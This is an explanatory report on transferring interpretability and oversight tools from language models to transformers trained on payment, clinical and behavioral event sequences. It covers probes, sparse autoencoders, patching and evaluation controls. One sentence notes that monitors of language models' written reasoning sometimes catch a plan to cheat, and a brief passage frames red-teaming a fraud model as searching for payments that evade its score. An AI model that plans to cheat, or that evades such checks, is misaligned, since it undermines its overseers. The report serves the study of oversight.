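# Can interpretability and oversight tools built for language models transfer to behavioral-sequence foundation models?

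## Models trained on behavior, and the tools in question

A behavioral-sequence foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on time-ordered records of what people do, such as payments, clicks, clinical visits or sensor readings, and then reuse for many prediction tasks. Most are transformers, the architecture behind chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT, but they do not generate text. A transformer for payments outputs a score, a predicted next payment, or an embedding, which is a vector of numbers that summarizes a whole history and that other models take as input.

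Researchers have put a lot of work into examining and controlling language models. Some of the resulting tools analyze a network's internal numbers, while others test the model from outside or monitor it in use. Whether these tools also work on models of behavior is now a practical question, because companies already use behavior models in credit decisions and to stop payments, and similar models estimate health risks from hospital records. When a model outputs only a number, people cannot read its answer for signs that something went wrong.

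Behavioral data consists of events, each a record in a history with a time and several fields. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) contrasts events with a language model's tokens, which are usually opaque entries in a fixed vocabulary. A purchase can include a description, a category, a price, a timestamp and a payment channel, and the retail records in that study contain on the order of a hundred million distinct actions. Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at the payments company Stripe, told The Stack that payments resemble language in their patterns and order but have fewer distinct tokens and fewer grammar-like rules. The two descriptions are compatible because a few tens of thousands of field codes can combine into a vast number of different events.

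Suppose that one card (an invented one) has made five payments in a week:

| | Time | Merchant | Channel | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 08:10 | Coffee shop | In person | €3.20 |
| 2 | Mon 18:42 | Supermarket | In person | €41.75 |
| 3 | Wed 08:07 | Coffee shop | In person | €3.20 |
| 4 | Fri 23:55 | Electronics shop | Online | €1.00 |
| 5 | Fri 23:58 | Electronics shop | Online | €899.00 |

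A tiny payment just before a large one is a familiar pattern in card fraud, because thieves first check that a stolen number works. The same pattern appears in an honest customer's payments if the shop verifies new cards with a one-euro charge.

### Three ways to train on a history

Labels for confirmed fraud and default are rare and arrive late, so developers pretrain on objectives that don't need them. Three such objectives are widely used.

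One training objective, predicting the next event, comes straight from chatbots. Given payments 1 to 4, the model assigns probabilities to the possible fifth payments, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the payment that actually happened. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that payment a probability of one in two, and 6.9 if it gave one in a thousand. Over billions of payments, this trains the network to pick up the coffee habit in the example and anything else in a history that helps the forecast. In *Your Spending Needs Attention*, Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) train nuFormer, the model of the digital bank Nubank, this way, one token at a time, where a token is a discrete code for an amount range, a weekday or a piece of the description. They chose the objective partly because assessing credit risk also means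 predicting the future. The card network Visa has two models of this type. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts all sixteen changing fields of the next transaction at once. Because there are more than 150 million possible merchants, training compares the right one with a sample of 1,024 others instead of with all of them. *TransactionGPT* (Visa Research, 2025) describes a model that can also generate several future transactions in a row.

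Another objective is to fill in masked fields. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, hide parts of a customer's history at the financial company Revolut and train the network to restore them. They mask individual tokens with 15% probability, whole events with 10%, and every value of a given field with 10%. In the example, this might hide the amount of payment 5, all of payment 3, or the merchant in every payment. The network uses context from both sides of a gap, which affects what its activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes at each position, can represent. In a masked model, the activation at payment 4 can carry information from payment 5, while in a next-event model it can carry information only from payments 1 to 4. The same measurement at that position therefore has a different meaning in each model.

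The remaining objective matches two parts of one person's history. Vernier, Barlier and colleagues (2026), in *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web*, split each browsing history at a random point and compute an embedding for each part. Training raises the similarity between these two embeddings relative to their similarity with the 2,046 embeddings of other people's histories in the same batch. The loss divides each similarity by 0.04 before exponentiating it, so a pair whose similarity is 0.1 higher gets about twelve times the weight.

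*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness of matching in payment data. A network can often pair the two pieces by activity level alone, because someone who makes forty small payments a week tends to keep doing so. The network then doesn't need to model how people use their cards and accounts. *TRIDENT-Seq* addresses this by drawing the wrong candidates from people with similar activity, and by matching the start of a history with a summary of what came after. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective in a much larger model for the payments company Ant International. Developers also combine objectives. Vernier and colleagues, for example, use the matching loss to shape the summary of the history and a masking loss to shape the activations at each position.

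After pretraining, developers usually fit a head, a small model that turns the embedding into one score, such as the probability of fraud. (This is different from an attention head, which is a component inside the transformer.) They may also fine-tune the pretrained network by continuing its training on labeled cases. One pretrained network can serve many heads, and any defect in the network can affect all of them.

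### Payment models in use

Payments are where these models have gone furthest into service. The five with the fullest technical descriptions differ a good deal in size and in how close they are to real decisions:

| Model | Objective | Scale | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAGMA (Revolut) | Masked fields | 10 million to 1 billion parameters; 24 billion events from 26 million users | Offline tests | Ostroukhov and colleagues |
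| nuFormer (Nubank) | Next token | 330 million parameters; about 500 billion tokens | Credit decisions, over 100 million users | Braithwaite and colleagues |
| TREASURE (Visa) | Next transaction | 3 layers; about 6 billion transactions from 30 million cardholders | Offline tests, with deployment in preparation | Yeh and colleagues |
| TransactionGPT (Visa) | Next transactions | Billions of transactions | Comparison with a production model | *TransactionGPT* |
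| Antom 3-in-1 (Ant) | Matching a history to its future, plus links between users | 6.9 billion parameters, 1.7 billion active per task | Live test with real decisions from August 2026 | Han and colleagues |

Almost all the performance figures come from the companies themselves. Nubank's is modest and fairly easy to interpret. Braithwaite and colleagues report a 1.25% relative gain in ROC-AUC, the chance that the model scores a random defaulter above a random customer who repays (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The baseline was a tree-based model using 291 hand-built variables, such as average spending over a given period. The gain persisted over six further months of data. Because the outcome is known only after half a year, the bank did not run a randomized live test of every variant. It deployed the model for all customers in one market, where a daily job rescores them.

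From June 8 to October 14, 2026, Ant randomly divided transactions between the new model and two older systems. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments. The 0.5% of payments that the new model rated riskiest included 29.79% of the risky transactions, compared with 7.39% for the tree-based system. From August 3, each model's scores also determined which payments the company stopped. Han and colleagues report that the chargeback rate, the share of payment value reversed after cardholders disputed it, was then 28.28% lower under the new model than under the tree-based system. That figure is a better guide to the effect on decisions than their headline figure of a 37.88% lower loss rate, which pools results across businesses.

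Other companies have published less. PYMNTS's *Banks and FinTechs Are Sitting on the Most Powerful AI Dataset* relays Stripe's claim that a model trained on tens of billions of transactions raised its detection of one common fraud on large businesses from 59% to 97%. The Stack reports a 64% improvement for card-testing attacks, which looks like the same result in relative terms. Razorpay, an Indian payments company, trained its Vulcan model on 4 billion payments and runs it on live transactions, according to the press release in Business Standard's *8x More International Card Fraud Stopped* (2026). JPMorgan has trained a single model for fraud detection, authorization and payment retries on up to 400 billion tokens. The bank says the model detects card fraud up to 85.5% better than its task-specific models, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026).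 Mastercard was at an earlier stage in March 2026, when Flinter's *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (2026) described training on billions of transactions and plans to combine the model with the company's existing fraud systems.

These companies gain accuracy but lose some legibility. A risk officer can read the column "payments in the last 30 days" and argue about whether it belongs in a credit decision, but nobody can do that with the 200th number of an embedding. At Nubank, the learned representation made many of the old columns redundant, and Braithwaite and colleagues found that they could remove 90% of those redundant transaction variables without losing performance. Flinter presents the same shift as an advantage because the new model may find connections that a human analyst would miss, but some of those could be connections that a bank should not use.

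Good results on some tasks also don't guarantee good results on others. The largest version of Revolut's model, PRAGMA, raised ROC-AUC for credit scoring by 12.4% relative to the company's existing model, but in detecting money laundering, PRAGMA scored 47.1% below the production system on the main accuracy measure. Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute this shortfall mainly to a structural limitation: the model processes each customer's history in isolation, whereas laundering shows up in the links between accounts.

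Outsiders can check little of this. Revolut publishes only relative results, Visa withholds the names of its data fields, and Ant omits its detailed architecture and training setup from its report, though Ant says it is committed to independent audits. Much of the evidence on whether the tools work must therefore come from related models.

### Clicks, clinical records, sensors and tables

Recommendation systems are the most closely related models. Their events are views, clicks and purchases, and predicting the next item has long been a standard training objective. *Progressive Alignment of Recommender Foundation Model through Multi-Phase Post-Training* (2026) traces how large recommenders grew from single-task rankers into general behavioral models. Some are far larger than any payment model in the table; Ostroukhov and colleagues cite one design that scales to trillions of parameters. The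 browsing model of Vernier and colleagues, by contrast, handles at most sixteen events per history, each with a publisher, an advertiser and an interaction type. The advertising company Teads has deployed it, and in a seven-day live test it raised the click rate by 2.13%. A wrong score there leads to a poorly chosen advertisement, so trying a tool on recommenders carries little risk, but the results give little indication of how much certainty a lender needs.

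In clinical records, the events are diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and admissions, which occur minutes apart during a hospital stay and sometimes years apart outside it. A model that predicts the next event can forecast later diagnoses, and a prediction head on its embedding can estimate the risk of readmission or death. Clinical models have an advantage for interpretability research because medicine already has names, codes and known causal relations for much of what a model might represent.

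Wearable devices produce data closer to a continuous signal. A watch records heart rate and movement at short intervals, and developers usually cut the recording into windows that they treat as events. This category also includes general time-series models such as Chronos, which converts a numerical series into tokens and forecasts series that were not in its training data. *TransactionGPT* points out that time series differ from payments because they have one or a few numbers at each step, whereas a transaction has many fields of different types.

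Tabular models are the best-studied relatives of behavioral-sequence models. TabPFN, the leading example, takes a whole table as its context, including rows with known answers, and predicts the answers for new rows in a single pass without further training. Its developers pretrained it on synthetic tables so that it would approximate Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities based on evidence. The first version handled up to 1,000 rows, and later versions handle up to 100,000. Because the rows have no time order, a probing or ablation result on TabPFN is evidence about how transformers handle numbers and columns, but not about how they handle a history of events.

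### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher fits on a model's activations to test whether some property can be read from them. In a model of card histories, the property might be whether the holder has a regular salary. A linear probe computes *w·h + b* from an activation *h*, with *w* and *b* learned from labeled examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to work on language in the 2010s, when researchers tested whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be read from a layer's activations. Payment papers also use "probe" for a linear model that predicts default from the embedding, but that model is a head, because it is meant to produce a useful score rather than a finding about the network.

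A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no list of properties in advance. It is a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary: *h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, with almost all of the *f* values at zero. Each entry *d* is an SAE feature, which researchers hope corresponds to one recognizable thing, perhaps "small online payment late at night". Barez and colleagues recount that researchers had scaled the method to language models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

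Reading a property from an activation does not establish that the model uses it. Ablation tests for use by removing part of the internal state, such as one SAE feature, and measuring how the output changes. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the card history above and on a copy without payment 4, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the fraud score moves back toward its value in the first run. Steering pushes the output a chosen way by raising or lowering the activation *h* along an internal direction *d*, giving *h + αd*, where *α* sets the strength.

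Attribution scores how much each event or field contributed to a single output, so a bank could report that payment 4 accounted for most of an alarm. The method is older than language models, and lenders already apply versions of it to engineered variables.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. For a chatbot, such an input is a prompt that draws out dangerous instructions. Red-teaming a fraud model means looking for a series of payments that a thief could really make and that keeps the fraud score low.

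Evaluation measures a model's performance on cases with known outcomes, overall or for particular groups and periods. Choosing cases that resemble those the model will be used on is harder than computing the score.

Monitoring continues after release. For language models, overseers monitor both the text sent to users and the reasoning that many models write before they answer, where they can sometimes catch a plan to cheat. Payment models write no reasoning, so overseers can monitor only the scores and the incoming events.

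### What "transfer" can mean

A claim that one of these tools "works" on a payment model can mean three things. Transfer of procedure means that the model's activations have the right form and the tool runs and returns a result. This is usually the easy part, since transformers for events and for text share most of their components. Transfer of findings means that the result is true of the model. This can fail when a probe with high accuracy on "regular salary" has picked up the age of the account instead, or when an SAE feature that looks like "late-night spending" responds to a time zone. Transfer to decisions means that the finding is strong and relevant enough to justify an action such as approving the model, blocking its release or overturning a refusal of credit.

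Yeh and colleagues provide a small case in which the three diverge. They took TREASURE's embeddings for 500 merchants, fifty from each of ten countries or regions, and projected them onto a plane. Merchants from the same country fell close together, the continental European countries formed a larger cluster, and Britain lay between that cluster and North America. The procedure transferred easily because one can project any set of vectors. The finding that the embeddings carry location is plausible, though it rests on a picture rather than a measured test. But the map could not show whether Visa's abnormal-behavior score treats purchases from some countries too harshly, since a network can store a merchant's country and give it no weight in a particular score. To find out, Visa would have to change the location information inside the model, observe what happens to the score, and then compare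 false alarms across countries on real payments.

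## How an event becomes tokens, activations and a score

Before changing the location information inside a payment model, a researcher has to find it, and where it is depends on how the model turns a payment into numbers. Visa's models are closed to outsiders, but Burakov (2026), in *EventGPT*, published a model of bank histories with its code and weights. It is apparently the first open generative model of banking events. It has 22.9 million parameters and trains in about two hours on a single GPU. The data are a public sample from one bank, with 100,224 clients, 38.8 million transactions and 66.3 million location pings over two years, and the original field values are replaced by anonymous integer codes.

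### One payment, step by step

Payment 5 on the invented card is an €899 electronics purchase made three minutes after a €1 charge. EventGPT would represent it as nine tokens: a marker for the start of the event, the transaction type, the time since the previous event, a subtype, an amount bin, and four codes that describe the payment's source and destination. One transaction in a thousand uses an unusual currency and gets a tenth token to record it. No token gives the merchant's name, the hour or the weekday.

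The gap token follows a fixed rule,

*dt* = ⌊8 ln(1 + *s*/8)⌋,

where *s* is the number of seconds since the previous event and the brackets mean rounding down. For three minutes, 1 + 180/8 is 23.5, the natural logarithm of that is 3.16, and eight times 3.16 is about 25.3, so *dt* is 25. One hour gives 48, one day 74 and thirty days 101. The values stop at 140, a gap of about ten years. Apart from the shortest gaps, each bucket spans roughly an eighth of the gap it describes. Bucket 48 runs from 54 to 61 minutes and bucket 101 from 28 to 32 days, so a client who returns after 29, 30 or 31 days of silence gets the same token in each case. The clock restarts at every event, whatever its kind. If a tenant buys a coffee between two rent payments, the token on the second one gives the time since the coffee, not the time since the last rent.

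Amounts go into 21 quantile bins, so each bin holds about the same share of the bank's payments. The bins are therefore narrow where payments are common and very wide at the top. If the largest 5% of a bank's payments start at €600, €899 and €9,000 become the same token, while €3.20 and €4.10 may become different ones. Burakov estimated the effect on prediction by rounding the amounts in a conventional set of engineered variables in the same way. ROC-AUC for predicting product purchases fell by 0.005 with 21 bins and did not change with 256.

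The nine tokens then pass through three stages. The two-layer event encoder lets tokens from the same event exchange information only with each other, and the model averages the results into a single vector of 384 numbers. The six-layer history decoder then processes each event vector using only that vector and earlier ones. It computes each event's position from elapsed time on another logarithmic scale, so one day spans 44 units at the start of a history and 0.09 units after 699 days. After each event, it outputs a hidden state that summarizes the history so far. The two-layer token decoder uses the latest hidden state to predict the next event one token at a time.

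Payment 5 therefore goes through the model twice. First it is something to predict from the hidden state after payment 4, with probability

*P*(type) × *P*(gap | type) × *P*(subtype | type, gap) × *P*(amount | type, gap, subtype) × …

and training lowers −ln of this product. Then it becomes an input that shapes the hidden state after payment 5. A fraud team could work with either pass, using the low probability of the payment as an alarm or fitting a head on the state that follows it. Burakov suggests the first use but could not test it, because the dataset has no fraud labels.

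EventGPT produces a customer embedding for a given date by adding a final "now" event, which contains only the time since the last real event, and taking the hidden state there. Two customers with identical payments therefore get different embeddings if one was last active a day ago and the other two months ago. A logistic regression head then converts the embedding *z* into a score, 1/(1 + e^−(*w·z* + *b*)). Burakov fitted ten such heads on the same stored embeddings to predict product purchases, first-time transactions and customer departures. The purchase heads performed slightly worse than a model with engineered variables.

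### Where a tool can attach

The averaging step matters most for interventions. Before averaging, the amount of payment 4 has its own activation, which a researcher can replace with the corresponding activation from another history. After averaging, a single vector mixes the payment's amount, type and gap, so removing only the amount requires first finding it with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Some experiments are easier later in the model, because the token decoder receives information about earlier events only through the 384 numbers of the last hidden state. Copying that vector from another customer's run therefore transfers everything the history contributes to the prediction.

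Nubank's nuFormer has no such stages. Every token can attend to every earlier token in its window, which spreads the influence of the history over thousands of activations. Burakov trained a flat decoder of this kind for comparison. It predicted a client's next location cell correctly 68–69% of the time, against 57–58% for EventGPT, because it can copy a field directly from a recent event. But its last state alone made a poor embedding, and Burakov had to average about 256 token states to match EventGPT.

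The five models differ in most of the choices that decide what a researcher can get hold of:

| Model | One event enters as | Amounts | Time | Training target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventGPT | About 8 tokens, averaged into one vector | 21 quantile bins | Gap in 141 buckets | Next event, token by token | Burakov |
| nuFormer | About 14 tokens, kept separate | 21 bins and a sign | Month, day and weekday tokens | Next token | Braithwaite and colleagues |
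| PRAGMA | Field-value pairs, summarized in one vector | Percentile buckets | Continuous gap, hour, weekday, day of month | Hidden fields, from both sides | Ostroukhov and colleagues |
| TREASURE | One vector | Continuous, on a log scale | Continuous gap, on a log scale | Next transaction, one output per field | Yeh and colleagues |
| TransactionGPT | One vector or a few "virtual tokens" | Continuous, on a log scale | Continuous gap and calendar fields | Next transaction, one output per field | *TransactionGPT* |

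WeChat Pay has tried using both a single token per event and several. *PANTHER* (2025) describes a model that turns each payment into one composite token, such as "credit card, $50–100, fuel, low risk". Of about two million possible combinations, the developers kept the 60,000 most frequent, which cover over 96% of past transactions. The rest share one "unknown" token. This is a drawback for a fraud model because an investigator would most want to tell the rare combinations apart. *SeqLLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later WeChat Pay system with about nine field tokens per event. Changing the amount in that system replaces only one token, which makes it possible to attribute a decision to a single field. With a composite token, the same change swaps in a whole new vector that the model learned separately.

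Other designs make even the input hard to decode. The virtual tokens in *TransactionGPT* are learned mixtures of all the fields, so a researcher who patches one changes an unknown combination of fields. *TRIDENT-Seq*, the payment-risk model that Han and colleagues built, hashes cards, devices and other field values into patterns of bits. Two different values get the same pattern only about once in a million, so a reused device is easy to recognize, but there is no vocabulary in which to look up a pattern. To identify the device behind a suspicious pattern, an analyst would have to hash the known devices one by one until one matched.

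A small change in an amount also affects binned and continuous inputs differently. If a researcher lowers €899 to €890 in EventGPT, the token probably stays the same, and so does every activation computed from it. In Visa's models, any change in the amount has some effect, which suits methods that measure sensitivity with gradients. With bins, though, a tester can try every possible amount, since there are only 21.

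Binning is clearly better for interpreting outputs. Suppose a history makes two payments equally likely, a coffee at €3.20 and a laptop at €899. With binning, EventGPT can put half its probability on each. The amount output in *TransactionGPT* is a single number that training pulls toward the average on the log scale, here about €54, which is not a likely payment for this customer. TREASURE outputs a distribution around a similar midpoint, but with only one peak. These two models also predict merchant and amount with separate outputs, so multiplying the two gives a sizable probability for a coffee at €899.

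The choice between masked and causal training also limits what a tool can do. Ostroukhov and colleagues chose masking for PRAGMA because they wanted embeddings for scoring customers and were less interested in generation. They did not train the model to continue a history, so a tester cannot simply generate the next events to see what it predicts.

### What language-model tools take for granted

Much of the language-model toolkit depends on conditions that papers seldom state, such as tokens being pieces of words. A person or another language model can read the passages in which an SAE feature is active and guess what the feature stands for. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes newer networks that translate a whole activation vector into a natural-language description. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that the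 vast majority of this research uses English-language models and English text. In EventGPT, by contrast, an SAE feature might respond to the token "s21=18808", whose meaning only the bank knows. This is a smaller problem for the bank's own staff, who have the key to the codes.

Chatbot testing also depends on prompts. A tester can word one question twenty ways, forbid something, or ask for a reason. EventGPT takes only a history as input, so it can't be given instructions. The closest equivalent to a prompt is an unfinished event, where the tester supplies a transaction type and a time gap and checks which subtype the model predicts.

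Generated text is missing too, but Li and colleagues show that starting from a language model can restore it. They added the event tokens to its vocabulary, trained it to translate them into plain sentences, and then trained it to answer questions about several events at once. The usual next step, continued pretraining on some 20 million merchant histories, damaged the model's language ability, cutting its score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, from 0.78 to 0.27. Framing the same prediction task as an instruction with its own prefix kept the score at 0.78. In a three-month trial alongside the existing system, 97.5% of the merchants the model flagged turned out to be risky, compared with 92.0% for the older language-model system. The model also writes a rationale for each decision, which reviewers can check, though it may not reflect what produced the decision.

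Finally, hundreds of language-model researchers can download the same weights, repeat each other's experiments and reuse a trained sparse autoencoder. The explanation toolkit *Interpreto* (2025), for instance, works on text models from the public Hugging Face library. Burakov's release gives event-model researchers a first common subject of study, but it is much less useful than an open language model, for a reason that Burakov explains.

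### A vocabulary that belongs to one bank

Users of a language model share its vocabulary, so one set of weights works for any text in the model's languages. EventGPT's 12,828 tokens represent the event types, field codes and categories in one bank's computer systems, and its amount bins are quantiles of that bank's payments. Another bank could load the weights, but its "type 1" would mean something else and its twentieth amount bin would start at a different sum. Even within one bank, rebuilding the vocabulary gives the tokens new numbers. Burakov therefore stores a fingerprint of the vocabulary with each set of weights, and the code stops before computing scores if the fingerprint doesn't match the vocabulary in use.

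The architecture, tokenization rules and training procedure carry over from one institution's model to another's. The gap tokens do too, because an hour is encoded as 48 everywhere. Findings tied to particular tokens or directions don't carry over, so an audit has to start again with each institution. For example, a probe direction for "regular salary" in one bank's model does not have that meaning in another's.

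Polleti, Santana and Fontes (2025), in *Open Banking Foundational Model*, avoided private codes by writing each payment as a short sentence with its direction, its amount in fixed steps such as $50, and the bank's own description. This let them train one model on 10 million accounts from about 10,000 North American institutions. However, text takes up many tokens. Their model usually has room for fewer than 20 transactions, and Braithwaite and colleagues calculated that text needs about 55 tokens per payment, so a window of 2,048 tokens would hold only 37. Among the four methods that Polleti and colleagues compared, the text models were at or near the bottom in predicting income and balance, but they were the best at naming the customer's bank. The embedding therefore still contains information about each institution's habits, and a tool that seems to work across banks may partly rely on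 it.

### What is left to inspect

A next-event model's richest readable output is its predicted distribution over the next event. Without further training, Burakov used this distribution to rank clients by whether they would make each of five kinds of transaction for the first time in the coming month. Ranking by the model's probability that the very next event would be of that kind gave a ROC-AUC of 0.79 to 0.92. A simple table of which events follow which, scaled by recent activity, reached 0.79 to 0.88, so a good part of the result comes from knowing who is active. The model also rightly gives regular payers a high probability of paying again, even though the task counts only first payments. For one kind of transaction, setting the score to zero for clients who had already made such a payment raised ROC-AUC from 0.72 to 0.91.

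Wu and Huang (2026), in *CADENCE*, built a model with this kind of output for the small-business lender Slope. It estimates when a customer or supplier will next pay or receive money, giving a separate probability for each of the next 200 days and one for no payment. If a firm pays either on the 15th or on the last working day of the month, the probabilities peak on both dates. An auditor can later compare each forecast with the bank statement.

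A causal model can also simulate futures by repeatedly sampling an event and adding it to the history. Across 16 simulated months per client, EventGPT's simulations averaged 15.5 transactions a month, exactly the actual average. When transactions were matched by type, a simulated month shared 46% of its transactions with the real month, compared with 55% for a copy of the client's previous month. This model's simulations are therefore usable for estimating how likely an event is, but poor at predicting what a particular person will do.

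The embedding and the score are always available but harder to interpret. With a linear head, anyone can compute exactly how much each of the embedding's 384 numbers contributed to a score, but the numbers have no labeled meanings. At Nubank, another network combines the embedding with engineered variables to produce the score, so an audit of the transformer alone would miss part of the decision.

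### Asking about an event that did not happen

A tester can also append an invented event to a real history and see how the prediction changes. For example, they could add a cash advance to a customer's record and check whether the predicted chance of missed payments rises. Burakov warns that the new prediction describes clients who had that history and that event, and does not estimate the effect of causing the event.

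The gap can be large. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 customers are short of money. These 100 default at a rate of 20% with or without a cash advance, and 80 of them take one. The other 900 default at a rate of 1% with or without an advance, and 90 of them take one. The advance doesn't change anyone's risk of default, but the default rate is about 10% among customers who took one and 1.5% among the rest. A model that predicts well will therefore raise its estimate when the tester adds an advance to a customer's history. The increase will be smaller if the earlier history already makes the shortage of money obvious, but nobody can tell from the prediction alone how much of it remains.

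*Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyzes the same problem in sequence models that choose actions. When a hidden factor influences both actions and outcomes, such a model wrongly treats its own action as evidence about the situation. The problem disappears without such hidden factors, but a bank can rarely rule them out.

Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) use a bolder term, counterfactual simulation, for editing clinical records and simulating what follows. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, they trained a next-event model on the records of over 300,000 hospital patients, then edited the records of people admitted with COVID-19 and simulated the following week 256 times for each. Raising C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, increased simulated deaths. Raising creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, reduced simulated prescriptions of the antiviral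 remdesivir. They note that the results match clinical knowledge, although raising the patients' age did not produce the expected trend in prescriptions or long stays.

Burakov's caution seems the better guide here. Raising the marker's value makes a record look like that of a sicker patient, and sicker patients die more often, so a model that had learned only this correlation would pass the same check. The drop in remdesivir reflects what doctors do when kidneys fail. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) would require a precisely defined intervention, defensible assumptions about who receives treatment and why, and validation against clinical evidence before anyone interprets such differences causally.

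The method is still a valid test of the model itself, because the edit causes the change in the score. The result is good evidence of how the model responds to a cash advance, but not of what cash advances do to people.

### What each tool needs

The table below rates four requirements from the perspective of a bank's own staff. Labels are known answers for the property or outcome being studied, and readable outputs are results or examples that a person can judge. Causal access is the ability to change an input or an activation and rerun the model. Outsiders need shared weights to run the model themselves, whether to repeat a finding or reuse a trained component.

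| Tool | Labels | Readable outputs | Causal access | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Partly met: plenty for field values, few for people's circumstances | Not needed | Not needed | Partly met: EventGPT for practice, but a new fit for each bank |
| Sparse autoencoder | Not needed | Partly met: staff can decode the events, but there is no text | Met | Missing: a dictionary fits one bank's model |
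| Ablation and patching | Not needed | Met: changes in a score or probability | Met | Partly met: EventGPT only |
| Steering | Partly met: few examples of the behavior to steer toward | Partly met: simulated events | Met | Partly met: EventGPT only |
| Attribution | Not needed | Partly met: clear field names, coded values | Met | Not needed |
| Red-teaming | Partly met: few confirmed frauds | Partly met: a low score, but no harmful answer to point to | Partly met: testers can edit histories, but cannot see how people would react | Missing: no common target |
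| Evaluation | Partly met: outcomes arrive late | Met: forecasts to compare with outcomes | Not needed | Partly met: public data from one bank |
| Monitoring | Partly met: outcomes arrive late | Missing: no written reasoning | Not needed | Not needed |

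## Probing for known properties

An analyst could test whether a bank's model represents regular salaries by fitting a logistic regression to the embeddings of 5,000 customers whose pay the bank has checked by hand. Like EventGPT's heads, the regression turns a vector into a probability, here 1/(1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*)) for an activation *h*.

To fit the probe, researchers choose *w* and *b* to minimize the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer) plus a penalty λ|*w*|², which keeps the weights small. For a quantity such as monthly income *y*, they usually use ridge regression, which minimizes the sum of (*y* − *w·h* − *b*)² plus the same penalty. They usually report ROC-AUC for yes-or-no properties and *R*² for quantities. *R*² is the share of the variance that the probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

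In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give a careful example of probing in language models. They fitted probes for 113 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, chose the regularization penalty using validation data, and measured ROC-AUC on separate test examples. For eight properties, they also tested the probes on altered inputs, such as text in another language, because ordinary validation data can't show how well a probe works when its inputs change. Researchers can run the same procedure on an event model without modification, but a high score is harder to interpret there.

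### Controls

EventGPT's embedding has 384 numbers. A linear probe with that many inputs can almost always separate 385 customers perfectly, whatever their labels, so its accuracy on those training customers is not evidence that the embedding encodes the property.

A control task with random labels measures how much of a probe's score on new cases comes from memorizing. Hewitt and Liang, who proposed the method for language models in 2019, gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. With payments, the analyst could toss a coin for each employer and give all its employees the same label. (A separate toss for each customer would be useless, because no probe could beat 0.5 on new customers.) A probe can predict these labels if the embedding identifies the employer and the probe can memorize each employer's label. If the salary probe reaches 0.90 and the coin-toss probe 0.85,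 the salary probe may also be mostly memorizing employers. Researchers can also keep the real labels and fit the same probe on a network with random weights, which shows how well the probe can predict them before the network is trained.

The test set should contain only people who are not in the training set. Burakov's evaluation of EventGPT has twelve monthly rows per client. If a client's March row were in the training set and their April row in the test set, a probe could do well by recognizing the client. Burakov therefore keeps all of a client's rows in the same set and also leaves the test clients out of pretraining. Repeated rows also make a result look more certain than it is if they are treated as independent. In a simulation with twelve related rows per client, the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.0102, while a formula that groups rows by client gave 0.0129.

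Testing on new people from the same months is still not enough, since a bank uses its model on months that come after the training data. Burakov pretrained a transactions-only version on data from before February 2022 and tested it on the following twelve months. Its mean ROC-AUC for predicting four kinds of product purchase was 0.789, against 0.793 for a version pretrained on the whole period, so leaving the later months out of pretraining made little difference. But the experiment changed only the pretraining period, and doesn't show how well a head trained on earlier months would work on later ones.

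For event models, the control that most often changes the conclusion is a comparison with simple counts of the raw events. Burakov counts the 200 most common tokens in each history over all time, the last 91 days and the last 30 days, without using any knowledge of what the tokens mean. A tree-based model then makes predictions from the counts. On one test fold, the mean scores for the four products were:

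| Input | History covered | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | EventGPT's window, about 250 events | 0.777 |
| EventGPT embedding, logistic head | The same window | 0.787 |
| Token counts | Full history | 0.803 |
| 114 engineered variables | Full history | 0.816 |

Over all five folds, the embedding averages 0.787 and the engineered variables average 0.808. Most of the embedding's information about what people buy was therefore available from the counts, without a network. A researcher who saw only the 0.787 might overestimate how much the network had learned from pretraining.

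The embedding adds some predictive information to the engineered variables. Burakov averaged the rankings from the engineered variables with those from a combination of EventGPT, account fields and token counts. This raised ROC-AUC by 0.014 to 0.017 in each fold, compared with 0.001 to 0.008 when EventGPT was left out.

### When the head is already a probe

A probe of a behavioral model can be almost the same thing as the product, whereas probing a language model is a side investigation. Ostroukhov and colleagues, who built Revolut's PRAGMA, call a logistic or linear regression on the frozen embedding an "embedding probe". It takes a couple of minutes to fit, and they use it to choose between saved versions of the network and to judge whether a new task is worth pursuing. Such a regression trained to predict default differs from the salary probe only in its labels.

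It is easy to check whether a linear head uses a property. Suppose the head computes the log-odds of default as *u·z* + *c* from the embedding *z*. If customers with a regular salary have the average embedding *m*₁ and the others *m*₀, their average log-odds differ by *u*·(*m*₁ − *m*₀). This difference can be zero even when the salary probe is very accurate, because *u* can be perpendicular to *m*₁ − *m*₀. In a language model, it takes an intervention to tell whether a property that a probe can read is also used, but here one multiplication is enough. Because the result is an average, two groups with the same average score can still have different shares of people above the cutoff for refusal. The result also doesn't show whether the bank should be using the property.

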